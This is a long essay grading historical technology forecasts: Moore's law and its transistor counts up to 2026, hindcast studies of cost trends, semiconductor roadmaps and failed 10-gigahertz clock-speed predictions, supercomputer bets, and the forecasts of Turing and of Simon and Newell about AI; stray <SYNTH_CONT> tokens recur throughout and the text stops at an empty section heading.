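Moore's own data support nine doublings. The most complex chip on his 1975 chart was a 16,384-bit memory made of charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which store bits as small packets of charge and pass them along a row of gates. Moore counted two components per bit, and he gave the total as 32,000 in *Lithography and the Future of Moore’s Law* (Moore, 1995). The exact total is 32,768, which is nine doublings from 64. His forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two, or one year early at the rate he had assumed.

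Even this score somewhat overstates the forecast's accuracy. Moore had forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but the 1975 figure is for the most complex chip on the market. He argued that the two numbers could not differ much, because the cost per component rises steeply beyond the minimum. The CCD memory was also unusually dense. Most chips of the more common type, dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), held 4,096 bits in 1975, which is a little over 8,000 components counted the same way. The forecast was seven or eight times that number.

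### Why Moore slowed the rate

*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) separates the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. The largest dies (the pieces of silicon that each carry one circuit) had grown about 20-fold in area. Finer lines and narrower spaces between them let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase, but sixteen annual doublings give an increase of about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as better ways of insulating neighbouring components and layouts that left less silicon unused. Using the true count of 32,768 instead of 65,000 reduces this factor to about 50.

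Clever design had contributed more than either larger dies or finer lines, but it had little left to add. The active parts of a CCD memory already sit side by side with almost no space between them, and Moore thought better packing might add another factor of four at most. He saw no reason for die area or line width to improve more slowly than before, but with less to gain from packing, he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s.

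His figures implied a slightly faster pace, since a 640-fold increase over sixteen years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, written for the law's fortieth anniversary, also gives 21 months as the average doubling time since 1975. Moore said in 1995 that he should have drawn this line.

Moore also got the timing of the slowdown wrong, because he knew what Intel, the company he had co-founded in 1968, was developing. Intel was about to announce a CCD memory with four times as many bits and was working on one four times larger than that. Moore expected these products to sustain the industry's growth rate, so he forecast another five years of annual doubling. Engineers then discovered that alpha particles from a chip's packaging could destroy the charge that represented a bit. CCDs were especially vulnerable, the new memories never went on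 sale, and growth slowed at once, as his calculation had implied.

His technical knowledge misled him again in 1995, when he saw no way for conventional optics to print features smaller than 0.18 micrometres. Manufacturers later printed much smaller ones with light. Both times the measured trend was a better guide than his expectations about particular technologies.

Many people quote Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) notes that Moore denied ever having said this. The difference matters when grading the forecast, because after ten years the 18-month version predicts about three times as many components as the two-year rule.

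### The two-year rule up to 2026

The rule's prediction for 2026 depends on the starting point. Doubling every two years from a 1975 memory chip with 32,768 components gives 25.5 doublings by 2026, or about 1.6 trillion components. A memory chip repeats one small cell thousands of times, so it can hold more components than a processor. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and applying the same rule to it gives 437 billion in 2026.

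The table compares both versions with real chips, in billions of components. All the actual figures are counts of transistors.

| Year | Chip | Actual count | Rule from 1975 memory | Rule from 1971 processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Intel Itanium 2 | 0.59 on one die | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | 80 on one die | 389 | 109 |
| 2024 | Nvidia B200 | 208 in a package of two dies | 778 | 218 |
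| 2025 | SK hynix 2-terabit flash memory | About 550 on one die | 1,100 | 309 |
| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin | 336 in a package with two large dies | 1,555 | 437 |

Moore counted components on a single die, so the totals for the B200 and Rubin overstate how well the rule has held. Each of Rubin's large dies has at most about 168 billion transistors, or 38% of the number predicted from the 4004. The error in the rate is still small, since going from 2,300 to 168 billion in 55 years takes 26 doublings, or one every 25 months instead of the predicted 24.

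The densest memory chips are flash, which keeps its data when the power is off. Manufacturers stack its cells in hundreds of layers, and each cell is a transistor that can store four bits. The 2025 flash chip in the table has half as many transistors as the rule predicts from the CCD memory of 1975, so the count has also doubled every 25 months on average. DRAM has fallen much further behind. A 32-gigabit DRAM die has about 69 billion components, counting two per bit, which is a sixteenth of the prediction for 2025.

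Growth in processor transistor counts has slowed considerably, which the long-run average doesn't show. The Itanium 2 had nearly three times as many transistors as the processor version of the rule predicts for 2004. From that chip to one of Rubin's dies, the count doubled only about every 2.7 years.

One cause is that dies have stopped growing. As Mollick (2006) explains, a larger die has room for more components but is also more likely to contain a flaw. Lithography machines also limit die size because they can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, which the H100 nearly fills. Moore projected a die of about 58 square millimetres for 1980. If area had kept growing 20-fold every sixteen years after that, a die in 2022 would have covered about 150,000 square millimetres, twice the area of the largest wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut dies). Manufacturers can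 get around the exposure limit by joining two dies in one package, as Nvidia does.

The American company Cerebras prints connected circuits across almost an entire wafer. Its WSE-3 of 2024 has 4 trillion transistors, five times as many as even the memory version of Moore's law predicts. If it counts as a single chip, the industry is ahead of Moore's law. However, it costs far more than an ordinary chip, and Moore's original forecast was about the chip size at which components were cheapest.

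### Testing extrapolation on other technologies

One accurate forecast is weak evidence that the method behind it works, and chip makers adopted Moore's rule as a target, which may have helped it come true. A hindcast tests a method more fairly by applying it only to data from before a chosen past year and comparing the result with what happened next.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) reports hindcasts on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer. Doyne Farmer, who trained as a physicist, was testing an engineer's method. The data were yearly costs per unit, adjusted for inflation, over periods of 10 to 39 years. The team compared six formulas, dropped one that fitted past data well but forecast badly, and recorded 37,745 forecast errors for the other five.

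The team used a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Its main rival was Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. In Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law.

Moore's law and Wright's law did almost equally well because production also tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and total production rises as e^(gt), where t is time, then cost is proportional to total production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. While both trends continue, forecasters cannot tell from the data whether time or experience lowers the cost. The distinction would matter if production stopped growing, because cost would then fall more slowly under Wright's law but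 at the same rate as before under Moore's.

Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and his colleagues measured each error as a logarithm and took its square root. The result was typically about 0.17 plus 0.025 for each year ahead. In terms of cost, a typical forecast was wrong by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of nearly 3 after twenty.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, changed the model so that it could also forecast its own errors. They treated cost as a random walk with drift:

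y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock that differs from year to year. The forecaster starts from the latest cost and extends the average change from there. If the cost falls unusually far one year, the forecaster does not assume it will return to an old trend line.

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because new shocks accumulate or because the forecaster misjudged the drift. If K is the usual size of a shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, the typical error in the logarithm is

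K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. A longer record shrinks the τ²/m term but does not affect the τ term.

For the cost of a transistor, Farmer and Lafond found a drift of −0.50, a fall of 39% a year, and shocks of 0.24. With all 37 yearly changes in their record, the typical error after ten years is 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37), or 0.86, which is a factor of 2.4 in cost. Because the cost falls so fast, the forecast is early or late by only about 1.7 years. The cost of American milk was far steadier, with shocks of 0.02, so a ten-year forecast is typically out by about 7%. But because that cost fell by only 2% a year, a 7% error amounts to more than three years of progress.

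The formula suggests that Moore was somewhat lucky. A ten-year forecast based on only five yearly changes is typically wrong by a factor of 3.7, and his was wrong by a factor of two. The comparison is loose because he forecast the number of components, not their cost.

Farmer and Lafond also used five yearly changes for most of their tests, and made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead for 53 technologies. Once they allowed for runs of good and bad years, the errors grew roughly as the model predicted. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless.

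The choice of technologies makes this result look better than it should. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, among them crude oil and nuclear electricity. They based this decision on each technology's full record, which a forecaster working in the past would not have had. On the other hand, experts did badly on one of the excluded technologies. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

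### Where extrapolation breaks

Simple arithmetic can show that some trends cannot continue. In 1995 Moore pointed out that semiconductor industry sales had been about 0.1% of the world's economic output in 1986. If the trend at the time continued, they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. He concluded that growth had to slow and said that a share much above 1% would surprise him. The actual share in 2025 was about 0.7%.

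A new technology can end a trend with much less warning. In March 1949, Popular Mechanics published *Brains That Click*, an article on computers that took as its starting point ENIAC, an electronic computer the US Army had used since the mid-1940s. ENIAC weighed 30 tons and had 18,000 vacuum tubes, the glass valves that did the switching before transistors replaced them. The article suggested that future computers might have only 1,000 tubes and perhaps weigh only 1.5 tons.

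The World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong* (2016) lists this forecast. The Centre for Computing History, a British museum, considers it perfectly rational for its time. Many people who repeat the forecast wrongly say the magazine claimed that no computer would ever weigh less than 1.5 tons.

The magazine's forecast was far too cautious, though, because it assumed that future computers would still use vacuum tubes. A tube needs a heated filament inside a sealed vacuum, which limits how small and cool it can be. Bell Labs had demonstrated the transistor in December 1947, fifteen months before the article appeared, and most new computers used transistors by the early 1960s.

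The 1949 forecast was too cautious even for computers with vacuum tubes. The LGP-30, which went on sale in 1956, had 113 tubes and weighed about 360 kilograms, roughly a quarter of the predicted weight. It needed few tubes because its designers used semiconductor diodes for much of the logic and a rotating magnetic drum for the memory. Nobody could have used Moore's chart in 1949, because its first data point was a transistor made in 1959.

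## How industry roadmaps and processor designers forecast performance

A new generation of chips needs printing machines, chemicals, test equipment and design software from many companies, which have to start work years before the chips go on sale. A trend line for components per chip gave these companies a rough date, but no list of the problems they had to solve by then. In the early 1990s, chip makers therefore began to publish a roadmap, a shared and regularly revised schedule of the technology they expected to need and when they would need it. Processor designers, whose chips carry out a computer's instructions, made their own forecasts, which covered speed as well as size.

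Both groups were good at forecasting the size and number of transistors. They were much worse at forecasting clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Their early clock speed forecasts were several times too low, and their later ones were several times too high.

### How the roadmaps worked

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, organised the first national roadmap in 1992 and revised it in 1994 and 1997. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then joined, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Each working group of engineers took one subject, such as lithography or the wiring between transistors. The group started from a target, such as the feature size for a given year, and worked out what its technology would have to achieve for the industry to meet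 it. The associations published a full edition every two years and updated the tables in between.

The roadmap's tables had a row for each requirement and a column for each target year, and in 2001 they extended 15 years ahead. According to SpaceNews, white blocks stood for proven solutions, yellow for promising technologies and red for problems without a solution. Engineers called a mostly red part of the table the "red brick wall". James Meindl, the Georgia Tech engineer who calculated limits for transistors, said in 2001 that the wall looked serious even five years ahead, but that this had generally been true for the industry. The number in a red block was what engineers would need, not what anyone yet had grounds to expect, so it is a little unfair to score every block as a prediction.

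The roadmaps were too cautious about feature size. The 1994 edition scheduled 70-nanometre features for 2010, the 1997 edition for 2009 and the 1999 edition for 2008. The 2001 edition scheduled 65 nanometres for 2007, but Intel was selling 65-nanometre processors by January 2006. Companies knew that their rivals had the same schedule, so they had good reason to try to beat it. Intel's internal plan from around 2000, which appears in AnandTech's *The future of Intel's manufacturing processes*, was more accurate and put the 70-nanometre generation in production in 2005.

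The ITRS ended in 2016. The number of companies making the most advanced transistors had fallen from nineteen in 2001 to four, and those four had less reason to share their plans. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, replaced the ITRS with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which starts from what data centres, phones and other systems will need and works back to the chip.

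### What designers predicted for 2000 and after

*Microprocessors circa 2000*, by four Intel engineers (Gelsinger, Gargini and colleagues, 1989), projected that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors on a die of one square inch. The engineers thought the die might hold several processors, which together would carry out more than 2,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). Tech Monitor reported that Intel expected clock speeds above 250 megahertz, or 250 million cycles a second. Gargini later chaired the ITRS.

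Intel released the Pentium 4 in November 2000. It had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.4 or 1.5 gigahertz (billion steps a second), according to Abort Retry Fail's *Intel and the New Millennium*. The engineers' forecast was 19% too high for transistors and too low by a factor of six for clock speed. The Pentium 4 also had only one processor, and Intel did not sell a chip with two until 2005.

The forecast of the transistor count is less impressive next to a simple baseline. Intel's newest processor in 1989, the 486, had 1.18 million transistors, according to the list in *Moore's Law*. Doubling that every two years gives 53 million in 2000, so the engineers' knowledge improved little on the trend alone. Two of their errors also cancelled out. The Pentium 4's die was only a third of the size they had expected, but it held about two and a half times as many transistors per unit of area as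 they had expected.

The engineers forecast too low a clock speed because they had extended a trend that was about to change. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, recalls that clock speeds levelled off in the mid-1980s and picked up again in the 1990s, when Intel's processors moved to a different type of circuit. Clock speeds rose about 50-fold over the decade. He credits better manufacturing with a factor of 13 and better design with a factor of 4. Performance grew 75-fold, from the 486's 20 MIPS to about 1,500 MIPS in 2000. He gives the 1989 forecast as just over 750 MIPS.

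Other people at Intel expected faster growth. In September 1989 David House, a vice-president, forecast a processor with 22 million transistors by early 1996 and one with 100 million at the start of the 21st century. The Pentium Pro of late 1995 had 5.5 million. House later became the source of the 18-month version of Moore's law, which he meant as a rule about speed.

Albert Yu, another of the 1989 authors, became head of Intel's microprocessor products and checked the team's forecasts partway through the period they covered. In *The Future of Microprocessors*, Yu (1996) reports that the team had expected a 1996 processor to have 8 million transistors, run at 150 megahertz and deliver 100 MIPS. Intel's best processor that year had 6 million transistors, ran at 200 megahertz and delivered 400 MIPS. The team predicted the line width exactly, at 0.35 micrometres.

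Yu then forecast 350 million transistors, 4 gigahertz and 20,000 MIPS for 2006. Intel's main new processor that year, the Core 2 Duo, had 291 million transistors. Its fastest version ran at 2.93 gigahertz and reached about 27,000 MIPS on a common test, using two processors on one die. Yu's largest error was in die size. He expected a square die 1.4 inches on a side, or about 1,260 square millimetres, which is more than a lithography machine can expose at once. The Core 2 Duo's die had an area of 143 square millimetres.

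These scores depend heavily on which chip is used for comparison. In 2005 the Sun Journal reported that Intel was about to unveil a processor with 1.7 billion transistors. Intel began selling that chip, an Itanium for large servers, in 2006. Most of its transistors were used for memory. Compared with the Itanium, Yu's count was too low by a factor of five.

Meindl's 1995 forecasts were for chips of any kind. He expected a billion transistors on a chip in 2000 and 100 billion before 2020. The largest memory chips in volume production in 2000 had about 270 million transistors, and chips with a billion followed around 2003. His second forecast came true for flash memory in 2017, but processors did not reach 100 billion on one die until 2024.

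| Forecast | Item | Predicted | Actual | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989, for 2000 | Transistors | 50 million | 42 million | 1.2 |
| | Clock speed | 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz | 0.17 |
| | MIPS, one processor | 750 | About 1,500 | 0.5 |
| Meindl, 1995, for 2000 | Transistors | 1 billion | About 270 million (memory) | 3.7 |
| Meindl, 1995, for before 2020 | Transistors | 100 billion | About 180 billion (flash) | 0.6 |
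| | | | 21 billion (processor) | 4.7 |
| Intel, 1996, for 2006 | Transistors | 350 million | 291 million | 1.2 |
| | Clock speed | 4 GHz | 2.93 GHz | 1.4 |
| | MIPS | 20,000 | About 27,000 | 0.7 |
| Intel, 2001, for 2010 | Transistors | 1 billion | 1.17 billion | 0.9 |
| | Clock speed | 20–30 GHz | 3.33 GHz | 6–9 |
| | Operations per second | 1 trillion | About 0.16 trillion | 6 |

### Why 10-gigahertz processors did not arrive

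By the late 1990s clock speeds had been rising quickly for years, and engineers expected this to continue. AFCEA, an association for military communications, quoted Yu's forecast that processors in 2011 would have a billion transistors, run at 10 gigahertz and carry out 100 billion instructions per second. A few years later Intel announced an experimental transistor and said that processors using it would have at least 400 million transistors and run at 10 gigahertz on less than 1 volt, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. Markov notes that the roadmap's working groups also expected 10 gigahertz for the 45-nanometre generation, which in practice ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

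All of these forecasts relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that shrinking a transistor and its voltage together keeps power per unit of chip area constant. Robert Dennard, an electrical engineer, published it with colleagues at IBM in 1974. The power that a transistor uses for switching is

P = a × C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance the transistor charges, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock speed, and a is the share of clock cycles in which the transistor switches.

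Suppose a manufacturer divides every dimension and the voltage by k. Capacitance falls to C/k and voltage to V/k, and the transistors switch faster, so the clock speed can rise to k × f. Each transistor then uses 1/k² as much power, but k² times as many fit into the same area, so the power per unit of area stays the same. With k at 1.4, the usual step between generations, a chip of the same size gets twice as many transistors and a 40% faster clock without producing more heat.

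Keyes showed that if the voltage stays constant, each generation produces more heat per unit of area. When the faster clock is included, this heat doubles with each generation.

Voltages stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and the supply voltage has to be well above it for the transistor to switch quickly, so designers had to lower both together. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and in real transistors, lowering the threshold by 0.08 to 0.1 volts raises that leakage about tenfold. The cause is the spread of electron energies that Keyes described, and making the transistor smaller does not change that spread. Leakage had been negligible when chips ran at 5 volts. By about 2004 it was a large part of a processor's power use, and supply voltages settled a little above 1 volt.

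A rough calculation shows how much Intel's 10-gigahertz forecast depended on voltage. The first Pentium 4 used about 52 watts at 1.7 volts. The processor Intel described would have 9.5 times as many transistors and a clock 6.7 times as fast. Intel's schedule paired the new transistor with the 70-nanometre generation, so each capacitance would be about 0.39 times as large. If the transistors switched equally often, the chip would use about 440 watts at 1 volt and 110 watts, a manageable level for a desktop computer, at 0.5 volts. Real chips of that generation needed about 1.25 volts, at which Intel's processor would have used about 700 watts, even without leakage.

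Several engineers foresaw the problem. Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that leakage near the threshold would not scale with everything else. Yu wrote in 1996 that power needed "breakthrough thinking" and that voltages would have to fall far below 1 volt. In 1999 Shekhar Borkar and Fred Pollack, both at Intel, warned that power was growing too fast. Gelsinger cited both in 2001 and plotted the power of future processors up to 2008. He called the results "prohibitively large for any practical application".

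Yet the same paper ends by forecasting 20 to 30 gigahertz for 2010. That was about half the 48 gigahertz that doubling the Pentium 4's speed every two years would have given, but it still required clock speeds to rise at least 13-fold in ten years. Intel's engineers had overcome every earlier obstacle, and Gelsinger may have expected them to overcome this one. But they could not change the energies of electrons at room temperature, so a physical argument was a better basis for this forecast than the trend.

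Gelsinger's paper also describes designers' next step, which was to use two smaller processors instead of one large one. Pollack had observed that doubling a processor's area raises its performance only about 1.4-fold. If the added area holds a second processor instead, the two can do up to twice the work of one, provided that the program can be split between them. If a 20% slower clock allows a 20% lower voltage, each processor uses 0.8³, or about half, of its former power. The two then use about as much power as one did at full speed and do up to 1.6 times as much work.

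Intel turned to this approach after cancelling its 4-gigahertz processor in 2004. In InternetNews' *Intel’s Gelsinger Mulls Past Missteps, Future Plans*, Gelsinger admits that the company was late to do so and says that his 10-gigahertz prediction was off by about 20 years. Intel's fastest desktop processors now slightly exceed 6 gigahertz in short bursts. Yu's forecast for 2011 was more accurate on total performance. Intel's leading desktop chip that year had about a billion transistors and managed over 100 billion instructions per second, but it used four processors running at 3.4 gigahertz.

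### Bets on supercomputers

Gordon Bell, an electrical engineer who led computer design at the Digital Equipment Corporation, assessed his own forecasts in a late-1990s talk, printed in Denning's *Talking Back to the Machine*. In 1972 he had predicted that semiconductors would improve for six more years and then level off. He explained the mistake by saying that a product took about three years to develop, so an engineer could see only two generations ahead.

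Bell was usually too optimistic about new kinds of machine. He planned a computer with 1,000 processors for 1989, but it was not available until 1996. Danny Hillis, who founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, was even more optimistic. He bet Bell that machines with very large numbers of processors would do most scientific computing by 1995. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Bell concluded that it is wise to bet against the optimist in the short term, and that the people furthest from the engineering are the most optimistic.

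Bell forecast the speed of the fastest supercomputers by multiplying the gains he expected from separate sources. The US Department of Energy wanted a machine that could perform 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second (a petaflop) by 2010, a 1,000-fold improvement. Bell expected a factor of 100 from Moore's law, 2 from spending more on one machine, 3 from combining the budgets of three laboratories and perhaps 3 from competition. The product is 1,800, so he judged the goal "possible in theory", although he doubted that anyone would reach it. IBM's Roadrunner reached a petaflop in 2008.

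Bell was less careful in forecasting memory chips. He started from a 1,000-bit chip in 1972, assumed that capacity would double every 18 months, and forecast 40 gigabytes on a chip in 2010. Those assumptions give about 40 gigabits, an eighth as much. The largest ordinary memory chips of 2010 held 4 gigabits, so even the corrected forecast was about ten times too high.

The next goal was an exaflop, 10¹⁸ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer had passed 10¹² in 1997 and 10¹⁵ in 2008, and another eleven-year gap would have put an exaflop in 2019. Many officials and researchers were aiming for 2020 or earlier. Horst Simon, a mathematician at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory who helps compile the TOP500 list of the fastest computers, bet $2,000 that nobody would reach an exaflop by then. His main reason was energy. Roadrunner, the 2008 machine, used 2.3 megawatts, so a thousand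 of them would have needed the output of two large power stations, and moving data was starting to use more energy than arithmetic.

Simon was right. Japan's Fugaku, which led the TOP500 list at the end of 2020, reached 0.44 exaflops on the list's standard test. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed one exaflop in 2022, three years later than the trend had predicted, and drew 21 megawatts. Simon and the engineers who warned about clock speeds each checked an extrapolation against a limit on power, and their forecasts were more accurate than the extrapolation alone.

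### Forecasters who controlled the outcome

One objection to these scores is that the forecasters were also making the chips. Intel's engineers could plan factories and designs to match their own predictions of how many transistors an Intel processor would have. On this view, Moore's law comes true partly because people adopt it as a target.

Moore's law was also easier to keep because its meaning changed. By 1975 Moore had switched from the chips with the lowest cost per component to the most complex ones. In the early 1980s the industry took the law to describe the density of memory chips, and later applied it to the transistor count or even the speed of processors. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips between 1965 and 1968, because he could find no product from those years that came close to what manufacturers could make. Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reprinted the chart in two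 popular articles in 1977 without this qualification, so the growth looked smoother than it had been.

Competition then led companies to treat the trend as a schedule. In the late 1970s American companies delayed their 64-kilobit memory chips to try out techniques for the following generation. Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory. The cost of making a memory chip fell quickly as production rose, so a company that came late had high costs just as prices were dropping. Trying to move faster than the trend was also risky, because untested techniques caused delays. By the mid-1980s the industry closely identified this pace with Moore's law, and from 1992 it recorded the pace in its roadmaps.

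Moore's earlier forecasts deserve more credit. His 1965 article was partly advertising, but no other company was bound by it. He later said of his 1975 forecast that he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around it". Both forecasts came close, though some of that accuracy came from inside knowledge. The last point on his 1965 chart was a chip that Fairchild had not yet released. This was a legitimate advantage, but it helped only with the first year or two of a ten-year forecast. After about 1985, the accuracy of Moore's law is evidence of the industry's planning as much as of anyone's foresight.

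However, a target alone did not make a forecast come true. Intel wanted 10-gigahertz processors and planned its designs around rising clock speeds, but it missed that goal by a factor of three.

Quantum computing gives a similar example. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In 2004 a panel made up mostly of physicists published a roadmap for the field that, according to Markov, forecast 50 physical qubits by 2012. Experimenters had entangled 14 by 2011, and IBM announced a 50-qubit processor in 2017, five years after the forecast date. The Canadian company D-Wave was selling a machine with more than 100 qubits in 2011, but it could run only one narrow kind of calculation.

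Markov blames the optimism on assuming solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them, and on overlooking important limits. Chip makers made similar assumptions in the red blocks of their roadmap, but they had decades of data on how quickly they solved such problems, and large sales to pay for the work. The physicists understood the physics but had only a few years of small experiments from which to estimate how long the engineering would take.

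### Current projections

The IRDS now projects little further shrinking. Its 2022 edition, with tables that run to 2037, projected that gate length would fall from 16 nanometres in 2022 to 12 in 2028 and then stay there, and that supply voltage would fall only from 0.7 to 0.6 volts over the whole period. From 2031, most of the growth in transistors per unit of area was to come from stacking them in layers, as manufacturers of flash memory already do. Stacking makes heat harder to remove, so these projections depend on power much as the clock-speed forecasts did.

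The largest computers now get faster by using more chips as well as better ones. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the performance of the leading ones had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. The number of chips and the performance of each chip had both risen about 1.6-fold a year, while cost and power use had doubled annually. If those trends continued, the leading machine of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors.

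## What the founders of artificial intelligence predicted, and what their critics predicted

The founders of AI had only a few small programs and no agreed unit of intelligence, whereas chip makers could check their forecasts against decades of measurements. The founders therefore relied on judgement, and most of their dates were decades too early. Their best critics correctly expected slow progress, but several critics also claimed that computers could never do certain things, and most of those claims have proved false or impossible to test.

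### Turing's forecast for 2000

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version now usually called the Turing test, the interrogator chats with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

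In 1950, Turing forecast that "in about fifty years' time" computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would choose wrongly at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this 30% figure, often treated as the pass mark, was only a prediction. Turing's criterion was whether interrogators chose wrongly as often when the game included a machine as when it was played with a man and a woman.

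Turing estimated the storage figure roughly. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end and thought that people used only a very small fraction of their capacity for the higher types of thinking. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits and the Manchester computer he worked with at about 165,000.

Turing's figure of 10⁹ bits was an accurate forecast of ordinary hardware. A new home computer in 2000 typically had 64 or 128 megabytes of working memory, which is 0.5 to 1 billion bits. But the figure looks much too low as an estimate of what the game requires. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from Meta that passed a Turing test in 2025, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Storing them at 16 bits each takes 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. A much smaller program might also pass, so the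 true error could be smaller.

Turing was less accurate about speed. He thought it was probably unnecessary to make computers any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The language model LLaMa-3.1-405B needs roughly 8 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations to produce each word or part of a word. A computer doing about a thousand operations a second, a typical speed in 1950, would take 25 years to do that many.

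Turing saw programming as the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years could produce the 10⁹ digits he thought were needed. To go faster, he suggested writing a simple program that could learn, like a child's mind, and then teaching it. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Developers now build language models in broadly this way, and they have trouble explaining what happens inside the models.

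The forecast about fooling interrogators had not come true by its due date. In 2014, organisers at the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had fooled 33% of judges in five-minute chats. The program was presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to overlook its poor English and odd answers. The event was also a contest rather than a controlled experiment.

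Researchers later ran controlled tests with large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of writing. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each participant had a five-minute conversation with either a person or a machine. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. Unlike the interrogators in Turing's test, they could not compare the machine with a person side by side.

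*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) restored that comparison. In its experiments, first reported in March 2025, 126 students and 158 people recruited online took part as interrogators or human witnesses. When the models were told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without those instructions, the rates fell to 36% and 38%, still above the 30% Turing predicted.

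Interrogators still could not reliably identify the human when they had more time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a repeat of the test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, in which interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed the test in Finland.

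Turing's forecast therefore came true by 2025 at the latest, at most 25 years later than he predicted. The size of the error is uncertain because 30% is a low threshold. In the three-party experiment, ELIZA fooled 23% of interrogators, while GPT-4o, a far more capable OpenAI model that the researchers had not given a character to play, fooled 21%. A program somewhat better than ELIZA might have reached 30% with these interrogators well before 2025.

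The Turing test may measure something other than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that it increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The models succeeded partly by making mistakes as people do, and he doubts that Turing had such traits in mind. But in one of Turing's examples, the machine pauses for 30 seconds over an addition and then gives an answer that is off by 100.

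Turing admitted in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. His friend Robin Gandy recalled that Turing intended the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda", to persuade people to take intelligent machines seriously. That aim gave Turing a reason to make bold predictions, much as wanting to sell chips gave Moore one.

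### Simon and Newell's four forecasts for 1967

Herbert Simon gave a talk in November 1957 and published it with his colleague Allen Newell in January 1958. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about the characteristics of programs.

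None of this had happened by 1967. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s. A strict grader could object that the program did not discover the conjecture, or that the result was not important enough. AI systems have since proved many new results, including answers to several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems in early 2026.

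The music forecast is vaguer. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard one piece by Bach, one by a living composer and one by David Cope's program, and voted that the program's piece was the real Bach. A generous grader could accept this, although the audience was not a panel of critics. The psychology forecast still has not come true. Most psychological theories are verbal or statistical, although psychologists often describe the mind as processing information.

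On a generous reading, three of the four events happened about forty years after the talk instead of ten. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that understanding great chess would lead them to "the core of human intellectual behavior". Deep Blue's win removed much of this reason for caring about chess, because the machine examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess.

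### Simon, Minsky and a disputed quotation

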